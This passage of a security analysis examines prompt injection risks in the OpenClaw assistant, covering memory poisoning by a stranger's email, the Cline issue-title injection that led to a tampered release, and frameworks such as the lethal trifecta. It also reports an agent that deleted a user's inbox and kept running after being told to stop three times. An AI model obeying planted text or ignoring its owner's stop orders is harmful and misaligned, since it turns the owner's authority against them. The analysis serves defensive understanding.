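| Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine | On | On, except in container images |
| Gateway requires a password or token | On | Required before it accepts outside connections |
| Unknown senders need the owner's approval | On | On for most chat apps |
| Outside content carries a warning label | On | On |
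| Tools run in a sandbox | Off | Off |
| User approves commands before they run on the computer | Off | Off |
| File tools can reach only the assistant's workspace | Off, except for one editing tool | Off, except for one editing tool |

Nearly all the protections that were on control who can reach the assistant, while those that were off control what it can do once the model has produced a tool call. A stranger's email gets past the first group without any trickery because the parent asked the assistant to read the inbox. The only remaining protection is the warning label.

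The developers know this, and the March page tells users to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the resulting damage. It also warns that restricting who can message the assistant does not rule out prompt injection. But the same page says that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and the defaults address that problem much better than they address prompt injection. OpenClaw later called these defaults conservative, which is a fair description of their limits on who can message the assistant.

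OpenClaw's developers built it as a personal assistant for one trusted owner, and a practical reason for leaving the sandbox off is that the default sandbox in later versions has no network connection, so turning it on would break many of the jobs people install the program to do. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) described the sandbox as optional in February, and it was still optional in the June release, version 2026.6.9. Even with the sandbox on, the parent's invoices would not be safe if the assistant kept its access to the mailbox. Similarly, *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an engineer's guide on Martin Fowler's software website, explains that a model inside a container, a common kind of sandbox, can still leak whatever the user has put inside with it.

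The defaults also mean that the count of advisories can understate the problem of prompt injection relative to ordinary bugs. Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concerned the model's context, against 121 for the gateway. But the March page tells researchers that the project usually closes reports of prompt injection alone without action, unless the attack also gets past a login, a permission rule or a sandbox. If the sandbox and the approvals are off, an email that gets the assistant to run a command may not have to get past any such barrier, so the project would record no vulnerability even though the user would have lost just as much.

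### How memory makes an injection last

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so OpenClaw gives it a memory by saving text in ordinary files. On 3 February 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) described these as a daily log and an optional file of long-term facts called MEMORY.md. The model writes to the files itself, often because the user asks it to remember something. By default, when a conversation has grown so long that OpenClaw is about to replace it with a summary, the program also runs a silent turn that tells the model to save anything important. The model therefore chooses what to keep while any text from strangers is still in its context.

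Now suppose the stranger's email asks the assistant only to note that the accountant has a new address, instead of asking for the invoices. If the model writes this into MEMORY.md, version 2026.3.7 will add it to the context on every later turn. It will appear in the same section as the parent's own preferences, without the warning label that surrounded the email. Some weeks later, the parent asks the assistant to send the invoices to the accountant. The parent has the authority to make this request, but the assistant looks up the address in its memory and sends the invoices to the stranger.

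Deleting the email would not have helped by then. Checking the later conversation for suspicious content would not have helped either, because the only thing in it from the stranger is an address that the assistant already treats as correct. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls this persistent context corruption. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect can spread between messaging apps, or between people who share an assistant, if they also share its saved state.

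Effects can also last outside the memory files. In March 2026 the model had a tool for scheduling jobs that keep running after a conversation ends, and another for changing OpenClaw's own settings. The developers protected dangerous settings with a hand-maintained list of forbidden changes, but the list missed some that new versions added. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, a model under an attacker's influence could then save changes to how OpenClaw runs commands or passes on credentials, and those changes would remain after the conversation ended.

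In later versions, the tool can no longer write settings directly. The assistant now requests a change from another part of OpenClaw, which checks the request against fixed rules. But with the default permissions, OpenClaw makes any permitted change without asking the user.

OpenClaw's later memory system, a more interesting repair, labels every entry in its index with an origin. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists the origins as owner, agent, untrusted and system. The program stores the label in a separate database column, so the model cannot promote an entry by writing that it comes from the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, once a tool has returned something from the network, the program treats every message the assistant writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted. The program keeps untrusted entries out of the process that selects notes for long-term memory. OpenClaw's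 *Memory overview* adds that if the program's records show a whole memory file is untrusted, it also leaves that file out of the automatic context.

These rules would probably keep the false address from reaching a later conversation by the ordinary route. But the developers acknowledge that a tool with the right access can still write to a file directly, even when untrusted entries are excluded, and they do not claim that the system stops every attempt to poison the memory.

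### The confused deputy

The assistant that forwards the invoices uses the parent's authority for somebody who has none. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. They could also give it the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler collected statistics for Tymshare in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records, according to an encyclopedia entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL. One day a customer gave the name of the billing file for the debugging output.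 The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer could not have written to the billing file directly, and the permission check correctly established what the compiler was allowed to do. According to a set of University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority. It could write to some files on the customer's behalf and to others on Tymshare's, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

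Attaching authority to each request can fix such a deputy. The customer supplies the name of a file along with an unforgeable permission to write to it, which security engineers call a capability. The compiler uses Tymshare's permission when it writes the statistics and the customer's when it writes the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it, so the compiler can't overwrite that file with debugging output even if the customer names it.

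David C called language models "inherently confusable" to contrast them with deputies like this one, which can be repaired. But an assistant also makes requests one at a time, and OpenClaw could in principle attach a different permission to each tool call, so what prevents the same repair?

The compiler's repair relied on its programmers being able to look at each line that wrote to a file and say whom it served. The line that wrote debugging output always served the customer, and the line that wrote statistics always served Tymshare. OpenClaw's programmers can't do this for a tool call, because the model computes the call from the whole context, and the call carries no record of whether the parent's words or the stranger's brought it about. OpenClaw could attach either person's authority to the call, but it can't tell which is correct. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because a model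 that has mistaken the stranger's request for the parent's will probably make the same mistake when it reports who asked.

But software can keep a record of what has entered the context. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. OpenClaw handles memory in a similar way. Once network content has entered the context, the program treats all the assistant's later messages as untrusted, because it doesn't determine which ones the content influenced. Applied to tool calls, the rule would protect the invoices, because a stranger has no right to forward them. But a strict version would also stop an assistant that had read the day's mail from reporting on it, because a stranger has no right to message the parent through the assistant's Telegram account.

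Another possibility is to limit what the assistant is able to do. For the question "Has the school written today?", the parent could give the assistant permission to search the inbox and to reply, and nothing else. Even if the stranger's email then misled the model completely, the assistant could not forward the invoices. This works because the parent can say in advance what the task requires, which is again not possible for the open-ended request about the accountant's email.

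David C's phrase is therefore right about the model but too pessimistic about the assistant as a whole. After the repair to Hardy's compiler, a customer could still name the billing file, but the attempt would fail. An assistant can have the same protection whenever its user can set the necessary permissions beforehand, and David C recommends ordinary software limits on what a model can do. The finer version of the repair, which gives each person's request its own authority, isn't possible when a language model reads both requests in the same context. Authority then has to depend on the task or on everything the model has read, and both are much less precise than tying it to the request.

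### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If the model can't be relied on to refuse, the next thing to establish is which combinations of access make a refusal necessary. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June 2025, proposed a test for one kind of harm, the theft of data. An attacker may be able to steal a user's data if an assistant has all three of the following:

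- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outside channel sends that data to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. Even with all three, it works only if the model follows the instruction.

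*Agentic AI and Security* describes a case in which a company's staff used a model to browse tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. Jira automatically copied in support requests from the public, so an outsider could write a ticket that the model would read. The ticket contained instructions to look for secret login tokens and record them in a comment. The comment looked like an internal note, but the public could see it, so the model could leak data by writing one. Loading a picture from a website can also leak data, because the picture's address can contain data and the website's owner can read the address in the server's log. A user who only stops an assistant from sending email may therefore still leave it other ways to send data out.

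In October 2025 Meta published a broader test called the Agents Rule of Two. It also has three conditions, two of them nearly the same as Willison's: the agent processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent should meet no more than two of these conditions within one session. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent or approve its actions, unless some other reliable check is available.

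The tests differ most in their third condition. Willison's covers only communication, whereas Meta's also covers actions such as deleting a file or changing a record. Meta's rule is therefore the only one of the two that covers sabotage, but it requires supervision only when all three conditions are met.

### An email assistant in eight configurations

A simple email assistant shows why that matters. It has three capabilities, and its owner can switch each of them on or off:

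- It can read new mail from strangers.
- It can read private material, meaning saved mail and files.
- It can act without asking, which here means sending and deleting mail.

In this example, the new mail contains nothing private, and the assistant can delete saved mail without being able to read it. Three on/off switches give eight configurations. "Possible" in the table means nothing outside the model prevents the harm.

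| Reads strangers' mail | Reads private material | Sends and deletes | Theft by a stranger | Deletion at a stranger's request | Deletion by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | – | – | – |
| On | Off | Off | – | – | – |
| Off | On | Off | – | – | – |
| Off | Off | On | – | – | Possible |
| On | On | Off | – | – | – |
| On | Off | On | – | Possible | Possible |
| Off | On | On | – | – | Possible |
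| On | On | On | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Theft needs all three capabilities and is possible in one configuration. Deletion at a stranger's request needs only a way for the request to get in and the power to delete, because an attacker can destroy a mailbox without knowing what is in it. It is therefore possible in two configurations. Jin and colleagues accordingly list theft and destructive action as separate aims an attacker might have.

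Any assistant with the power to delete can delete something by mistake, and half of the configurations include that power. Li and colleagues call this kind of mistake harmful misoperation. The user gives a vague instruction, or the assistant misreads the situation, and the assistant does something irreversible with the user's full authority. No stranger is involved, so even a perfect line between data and code would not prevent it.

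An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can act, but has no private material, passes Willison's test. That is fair, since he offered it as a test for theft. Whether the assistant passes Meta's test depends on what "sensitive systems" means. If it means systems that hold secrets the assistant could read, the assistant meets two of the three conditions and may run without supervision, although a stranger could get it to delete the owner's mail. If a mailbox counts as sensitive because losing it would harm the owner, the assistant meets all three. The second reading is safer, but under it almost any power worth worrying about meets two conditions by itself, and the rule comes close to forbidding an agent with such a power from reading untrusted content unsupervised.

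The gap is wider in practice because sending and deleting are usually separate permissions. With separate switches for them, the assistant has sixteen possible configurations. A stranger can cause deletion in the four where the assistant reads strangers' mail and can delete. Only one of those four also has private material and the power to send, which would complete the trifecta. If an owner who has read about the trifecta switches off sending, that prevents the theft, assuming the assistant has no other way to get data out, but a stranger can still destroy the mailbox as easily as before.

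A real inbox also allows fewer safe configurations than the table suggests. New mail includes password-reset links, medical appointments and bank notices, so an assistant that reads it has both untrusted content and private data from the start. That leaves only an ordinary email assistant's ability to act without asking to restrict. OpenClaw's users can partly restrict this, but its later versions by default let an assistant with the messaging tool send messages to other conversations, and even to other messaging services.

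Memory makes the conditions even harder to count. Meta's rule applies to one session at a time, on the reasonable assumption that a new session begins with a clean context. Suppose that on Monday an assistant reads strangers' mail and can write notes, but has no access to private material. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads no new mail but can open private files and send messages. Each session meets two of the three conditions. But if a note from Monday contains a stranger's instruction and OpenClaw adds it to Tuesday's context, Tuesday's session meets all three. Anyone applying either test has to count the memory file as untrusted content, unless something other than the model has kept strangers' words out of it.

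## Which of the article's incidents turn on the missing line

A missing line between data and code can explain an incident only if a system received content as data and then carried it out as an instruction. The attack on the coding assistant Cline clearly meets that condition. Most of the other incidents in Krebs's article do not, and some involve no text from a stranger.

### How an issue title led to an altered release

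Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a change. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated triage tool that used Anthropic's Claude to give each new issue a first response and allowed the model to run shell commands. Before the end of the month, security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that a stranger could abuse the tool. His post *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains that the tool pasted each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, so anyone who opened an issue could write part of the prompt.

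Khan tested the flaw in a copy of the project, and Claude followed the planted instruction every time. He reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times over the next five weeks, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage tool within half an hour.

Somebody else had already used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown person had opened the issue on 28 January and closed it five minutes later. Its title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The wording came from Khan's experiments, which he had left in a public copy of the project. Khan denied that the account was his, and Bargury has high confidence that somebody else carried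 out the attack.

The package contained code that would run on the triage tool's machine. From there, an attacker could work towards the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have some of these credentials and saying they still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which wrongly answered the next day that it had replaced them all. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), its staff had deleted the wrong token (a long password used by programs), and the page they used to check their work did not show the exposed one.

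On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers download packages. It matched the previous version except for one added line, which installed OpenClaw along with Cline. The altered version remained available for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, put the number of downloads at about 4,000. The change did not affect the versions of Cline that run inside code editors, which most of its users have.

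### The step that needed prompt injection

Prompt injection got the attacker only as far as the triage tool's machine. The tool could not publish anything, and as Willison (2026) noted on 6 March, it had no access to the most important credentials. The rest of the attack relied on ordinary weaknesses in the way Cline built and released its software:

- Automated jobs in the project shared a store of saved files. The nightly release job loaded program components from it, so code running in the triage job could leave altered components there for the release job to run.
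- The release job had the publishing credentials, and those for experimental nightly versions also worked for ordinary releases.
- Cline did not revoke the stolen token, even after Khan's warning.
- Cline had set up a safer way of publishing, which uses short-lived credentials from its own build system, but had apparently left the older kind of token switched on. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, inferred this from the records of the two releases.

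These weaknesses have nothing to do with language models. Khan points out that attackers have long known about each technique, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) likewise finds the attack notable only for combining them. But attackers previously had to get into a build system some other way, such as by getting a project to accept their code or taking over a developer's account, whereas the triage tool let in anyone who could write a sentence.

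The public evidence does not establish how the attack began. Khan found failed release jobs between 31 January and 3 February with traces of a tool he had published for this kind of attack. He calls the triage tool the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) says nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Cline's own account describes what an attacker could have done with the triage tool, without saying that this one did. The hostile issue, the failed jobs three days later and the stolen token make it very probable that the injection was the first step, but that is an inference.

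If so, an enforced line between data and code would have stopped the attack at the title. The triage tool built its prompt the way the shop's website built its database query, by pasting a stranger's words into its own instructions. It lacked even the weak protection of a role tag. Cline could have passed the title separately and marked it as outside text, which might have helped, but no setting would have made the model treat it strictly as data. Khan advised removing the model's ability to run commands or change files, a defense that works even if the title completely misleads the model.

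Bargury found that the same account had attacked a test project belonging to New Relic, a software company, the day before it opened the Cline issue. It exploited a tool that pasted the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code) into a shell command. The attacker tried the same idea first against ordinary software and then against a language model. A programmer can fix the shell command flaw by passing the branch name as a parameter, but there is no equivalent fix for Cline's prompt.

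Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter, partly because the New Relic project was there for outsiders to test. The package the attacker chose to install was also harmless in itself. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a demonstration by a security researcher, and Plate says the attack was more like a prank. But a responsible researcher would not have published the altered version to thousands of strangers, and nobody has identified the attacker.

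Opinions about how serious the attack was depend on whether one measures the harm done or the power the attacker gained. Cline's advisory, as recorded in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), lists the severity as "low" because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nothing else in the package had changed. Bargury objects that an attacker who can publish under Cline's name has gained as much power as an attacker can. Both views are reasonable, but Bargury's is better for judging the triage tool's design, because Cline's users were just lucky that the attacker held back.

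### How much access the unwanted OpenClaw had

Krebs on Security reports that thousands of systems ended up with a rogue copy of OpenClaw "with full system access". That phrase is misleading for those machines. It comes from *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a blog post by grith, a company that was about to launch a security product for coding agents.

Installing OpenClaw only puts its files on the computer. According to the instructions that OpenClaw published in early February, the user also has to set up the program, connect a messaging app and start the gateway. The line that the attacker added only installed OpenClaw. Plate found that it did not install or start the gateway as a background service. A reader of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines (grith.ai)* (2026), on the technology news site LWN, pointed out that OpenClaw also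 needs an account with a model provider before it can do anything. A developer who installed the altered version of Cline and had never used OpenClaw therefore received a program that was not running and was not connected to a model.

Likhith came to the opposite conclusion. He describes OpenClaw as a persistent foothold for an attacker because it installs itself as a background service, restarts with the computer and can run any command. That description fits OpenClaw after somebody has set it up, but not what the altered package did.

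For a configured assistant, the phrase is much closer to the truth. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as its user. It can therefore usually do whatever the user can, but not everything an administrator can. On some machines, however, the user can become an administrator without a password.

"Full system access" would have been a fair warning about the altered release itself. The added line ran automatically on every machine where someone installed the release, with that person's permissions, and it could have done something much worse than install OpenClaw.

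The figure of 4,000 is plausible, but the number of people affected may have been a good deal smaller. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Some of those may have come from companies' build servers rather than developers' machines, since build servers fetch packages automatically, sometimes many times a day.

### Summer Yue's inbox

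Krebs quotes Summer Yue's joke about telling OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and watching it delete her inbox anyway. Willison reproduced Yue's explanation of the cause on 23 February. She had told the assistant to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation ran out of space, and OpenClaw replaced the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote.

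No attacker was involved, and there is no sign that any email contained an instruction to the assistant. In the table of eight configurations, this incident is the deletion by mistake. The OECD's incident monitor also classes it as a malfunction (*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, 2026).

The assistant lost an instruction from its owner. This is almost the reverse of a prompt injection, in which an assistant acts on somebody else's text as an instruction. An enforced line between data and code would not have prevented the failure, because it only limits what data can do and does not guarantee that the assistant keeps a real instruction.

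Yue's incident is still connected to the missing line. Her order was only text in the context, with no more protection than the emails around it, so a summary could leave it out. VelvetShark notes that she gave the order in chat and never saved it to a file. An order saved in the memory file would still have been in the context after the compaction, but it would have worked only if the model obeyed it. A rule in ordinary software that blocked every deletion without Yue's confirmation would have worked regardless of what the summary included.

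The screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on, then told the assistant to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept running commands. Her own diagnosis, that it had lost an earlier instruction, explains why the deletions began but not why they continued after she told it to stop. An owner needs a way to stop an assistant that doesn't depend on the model following a message, and Yue had to run to her computer for that.

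According to VelvetShark, the assistant apologised after the incident and wrote a rule into MEMORY.md requiring it to show a plan and get approval before any bulk operation. The rule should survive the next compaction, but it is only text, and the model may not follow it.

### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw's owner manages it through a browser-based control panel. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly found some of these panels badly configured. Krebs reports that an outsider who got into one could read every credential the assistant used and months of private messages. The outsider could also write to the owner's contacts as the owner, or change what the owner saw.

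The cause was what Bitdefender calls a classic deployment misconfiguration. OpenClaw automatically approved connections from the machine it was running on, which makes sense if only the owner uses that machine. But many people ran it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on. OpenClaw could then treat traffic that came through the proxy as if it came from its own machine.

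The control panel exists to accept commands, so OpenClaw did not turn data into code by carrying out the commands that arrived there. The problem was that it did not check who had sent them. Signaling System 7 left telephone networks with the same problem. An attacker could have done just as much through a badly secured control panel for a program without a language model, if that program had the same access to the owner's accounts.

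The headline counts include all panels exposed to the internet, even those that required a login. According to HackingPassion, O'Reilly's scan found more than 1,800 panels. Eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 exposed panels on 31 January, but noted that most still required a token before a visitor could see or do anything.

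TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* (2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight saw 679 exposed installations on 27 January and 31,674 by 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, another security firm, counted 40,214. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, which does not show that the intruders came in through OpenClaw. By 12 February its count had passed 135,000. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) notes that this was far above figures reported earlier the same day. People cannot have set up that many new installations within hours, so much of the jump must have come from the scanning.

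It is therefore hard to say whether exposure has fallen since. A Censys search on 31 March found 63,070 live installations. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares this with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure dropped by about 53% in six weeks, but the two figures come from different scanners. Censys's own count had almost tripled since January. Even that comparison is rough, because the January search looked for web pages with the project's two earlier names in their titles, while the March search identified the software differently.

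The most recent figure is from October 2026. The Axios story *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports Censys's finding that exposed AI software of all kinds had grown by 63% in nine months. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the growth in exposed industrial control systems as 4% over the same study. An automated summary of the Axios story, ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), puts the number of exposed OpenClaw panels at more than 54,000. If that is right, nine months after O'Reilly's warning there were about two and a half times as many exposed panels as Censys had counted in January, though fewer than in March.

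Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, also had an ordinary fault. A misconfigured database exposed its agents' access keys and private messages, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026).

### Skills that people install in order to be obeyed

Malicious skills are harder to classify. In January 2026 O'Reilly showed he could put a skill with a hidden backdoor on ClawHub, as 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported. Criminals did the same on a larger scale. In February the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of everything on ClawHub, posing as productivity and cryptocurrency tools. According to TechTarget, these skills stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Within 15 days, the number of malicious skills researchers had found more than doubled.

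At that time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. ClawHub did not review the code, require a signature or scan anything automatically. OpenClaw has since added scanning through VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. But *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

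This is arguably the blurring that Krebs describes. A skill may be a page of English, and a person who would hesitate to run a stranger's program might readily install it. The page then controls a program with access to the person's files. On this view, the program carried out harmful text because nobody recognised the text as code.

The assistant did not mistake data for code when it followed a malicious skill from ClawHub. People install a skill because they want the assistant to follow it, so its text is code once installed, whatever it looks like. A system that enforced the line between data and code would still let the skill through, just as a computer runs a malicious program that its owner has chosen to install. Many of these skills also did their damage by delivering ordinary malware. The user mistakenly trusted the author, and ClawHub should have checked the skill before publishing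 it.

The line between data and code would matter if an email persuaded an assistant to find and install a skill by itself, because the email is data and the assistant would be wrongly acting on it as an instruction. The attack on Cline's triage tool worked much like this, except that the tool installed a package instead of a skill.

For a skill that the user has chosen, limiting its permissions is more useful than drawing a line between data and code. Somebody who installs a calendar skill has presumably not agreed to let it read saved passwords. But CyberDesserts points out that any skill OpenClaw loads gets system-level access, so the program cannot restrict a calendar skill to the calendar. Giving each skill only the permissions it needs would limit the damage it could do, without anyone having to decide whether its text was malicious.

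Security advisories give little idea of how common malicious skills are, because an advisory describes a flaw in OpenClaw, and a malicious skill can work without one if the user installs it willingly. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 28 (6%) concerned the distribution of skills and plugins.

### The FortiGate campaign

In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in five weeks. CJ Moses of Amazon, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, said the attacker used one commercial AI service to write tools and plan attacks, and a second for help moving around inside particular networks. The attacker once gave one of the services a full description of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to break into more of it.

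The AI services were doing what their user asked. No third party or misleading document was involved, so an enforced line between data and code would have changed nothing. Such a line does not distinguish good instructions from bad ones when both come from the user. A model might have refused to help, but that would depend on the safeguards that jailbreaking tries to defeat.

The case does bear on another of Krebs's three blurred lines, the one between an expert hacker and a beginner. The attacker got in through management pages exposed to the internet and weak passwords with no second login step, and moved on to easier targets when a network was better defended. Moses attributes the attacker's success to efficiency and scale, not to deeper technical skill. This suggests that AI let a beginner attack many more badly protected devices than before, but not that it let a beginner do everything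 an expert can. The remedies, such as closing the management pages and requiring a second login step, are also familiar.

### Orca Security's forecast

Unlike the other cases, Orca Security's warning describes a hypothetical attack. Roi Nisimi and Saurav Hiremath of Orca argue that an intruder could try to reach more valuable systems in a company's network by planting instructions in overlooked fields that the company's AI agents read. An agent with wider access than the intruder might then carry out those instructions, which would make it a confused deputy.

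An intruder who can edit a server's description but not log in to the server might write an instruction in the description for an agent that does have a login. This attack would depend directly on the missing line between data and code, because the agent would have to follow text it should only have read as a description. Enforcing the line would prevent the attack, but the intruder would still be inside the network and could try other methods.

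The attack on Cline is good evidence that the forecast is realistic. An issue title is the kind of field that a designer might overlook, and the triage tool gave an outsider a way to reach the release system. The main difference is that the attacker in Orca's forecast would start inside, which could make the attack easier because companies may trust text in their own records without checking who could have written it.

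A later case partly resembles Orca's scenario. Claw Times reported that a criminal was offering to sell access to the computer of a chief executive who was using OpenClaw at the time. The assistant kept its notes in unencrypted text files, so a buyer could read whatever it had recorded about the executive and the business. The case shows why an intruder would value an assistant, but it does not confirm the method Orca describes, because a buyer with stolen access would not need to inject any instructions.

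### The incidents compared

Reports from OpenClaw's users show a similar mixture. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified 521 instances of security weaknesses described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Problems with access, such as overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, exposure of information or services 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. The injection category comes from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and includes older flaws such as SQL injection, so the share in which a model obeyed somebody else's text may be smaller. But such cases may also be underreported, because an owner might never notice that their assistant had followed an instruction in an email.

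The table applies the same test to each case in Krebs's article.

| Incident | Cause | Would an enforced data-code line have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered release of Cline | Very probably an instruction in an issue title, followed by weaknesses in the build system and a failure to revoke a stolen token | Yes, at the first step, if the attacker got in through the title |
| Summer Yue's inbox | By her account, OpenClaw lost her instruction when it summarised a long conversation | No |
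| Exposed control panels | Misconfiguration, with internet traffic mistaken for local traffic | No |
| Moltbook's exposed data | Misconfigured database | No |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | Users installed hostile instructions and software from a collection that nobody checked | No, if the user chose to install the skill; yes, if an email or web page got the assistant to install it |
| FortiGate campaign | An attacker used AI services against devices with weak passwords and exposed management pages | No |
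| Orca's warning about agents inside a breached network | Forecast: an intruder plants instructions where a company's agents will read them | Yes, for the planted instructions, but not for the original break-in |

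## How practitioners reacted in March 2026

Most people who discussed assistants like OpenClaw that month thought the assistants were dangerous, but they disagreed about which part of the system was at fault and therefore about what would help.

Readers responded directly to Krebs's article in two places: the 30 comments beneath it on KrebsOnSecurity, and the thread in Slashdot's *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts*, where a reader had posted an excerpt. A discussion on LWN, under a link to grith's blog post about the attack on Cline, began three days before the article and ran until 11 March. Its participants argued about data and code at greater length than Krebs did, but none mentioned the article.

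The commenters are self-selected, and most used pseudonyms, so a reader can't check what they do for a living. Many of the comments are jokes or general despair about AI, and one comment under the article advertises a script for a Roblox game. The number of commenters who hold a view therefore tells us very little about what security practitioners believe, and each argument has to be judged on its merits.

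### A new kind of model

On LWN, a commenter called kleptog wrote on 6 March that attacks like the one on Cline would continue until somebody invented a language model that cleanly separates instructions from data. Another commenter, josh, doubted that anyone was trying. Strict separation would require a completely different architecture, josh said, and the industry seemed to prefer adding more processors to the current one. kleptog replied that somebody had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and that a few dedicated people would eventually invent its successor. The processors, kleptog added, would be useful for that too. rgmoore pointed out that nobody can schedule an invention, so the processors might be obsolete by then.

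Researchers had been working on such models since 2025, so josh was too pessimistic, though no design has yet achieved the complete separation josh asked for.

Wol, also on LWN, thought that a successor to today's models would be just as vulnerable unless it was not Turing complete, a condition that would make it harder to build. Such a system would be unable to carry out some computations that a general-purpose computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. Wol gave the example of BPF, a language for small programs that run inside the Linux operating system. Its designers restricted it so that they could prove programs safe, but users have pressed for features that would undo the restriction. rgmoore answered that a machine as intelligent as a person would presumably have to be Turing complete, and that some openness to manipulation may come with intelligence.

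Wol's condition seems misplaced. A database that uses parameters never runs a surname as a command, no matter how powerful its own language became. The protection comes from controlling who can give the machine commands, and limiting what the machine can compute adds nothing to it.

A Slashdot commenter made Schneier's comparison with AT&T's old telephone exchanges. Another replied that the telephone companies could move their control signals to a separate channel, whereas a language model has only one channel and works by treating everything as language. This commenter expected that if data and control are ever separated, it will be in some other type of AI.

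That describes the models people were connecting to OpenClaw quite well, but not every possible language model. ASIDE and its successors have a second channel for the origin of each token, though this doesn't yet stop every injected instruction.

### The program around the model

On 10 March, excors argued that the danger comes from the program around a language model, which uses the model's untrustworthy output to trigger sensitive actions. excors considered the model itself harmless because it only takes in text and returns text. According to excors, the program would have the same problems if its developers wrapped it around `echo`, a command that only prints back the text it receives.

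If OpenClaw passed its context to `echo` instead of to a model, a tool call that a stranger had written into an email would come back unchanged, and OpenClaw would run it with the parent's access. `echo` is neither intelligent nor random, so neither property is necessary for the harm.

excors proposed two remedies, both borrowed from web programming. A website that displays visitors' comments can convert the special characters in them, so that the browser shows a planted script as text instead of running it. The site can also tell the browser to refuse such scripts altogether. Ideally it does both. With an assistant, excors doubted that anybody could constrain the model's output reliably, since an attacker can always find a way to get particular text out of it. Removing capabilities would work, but nobody wanted to do it, because "all the hype and money" was in agents that avoid human supervision.

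kleptog replied the next day that developers can constrain a model's output to some extent. OpenAI's models have a mode in which, at each step, the software allows only those tokens that could continue a valid piece of JSON, a common format for structured data. The same method would work for any format whose grammar a program can check quickly enough, though it needs closer access to the model than most companies allow.

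A grammar of this kind controls the form of a tool call, and a call that forwards the invoices to the stranger is as well formed as one that sends them to the accountant. A developer could write a stricter grammar that allows the model to produce only the accountant's address. That would stop the theft, but only because a person had decided in advance where invoices may go.

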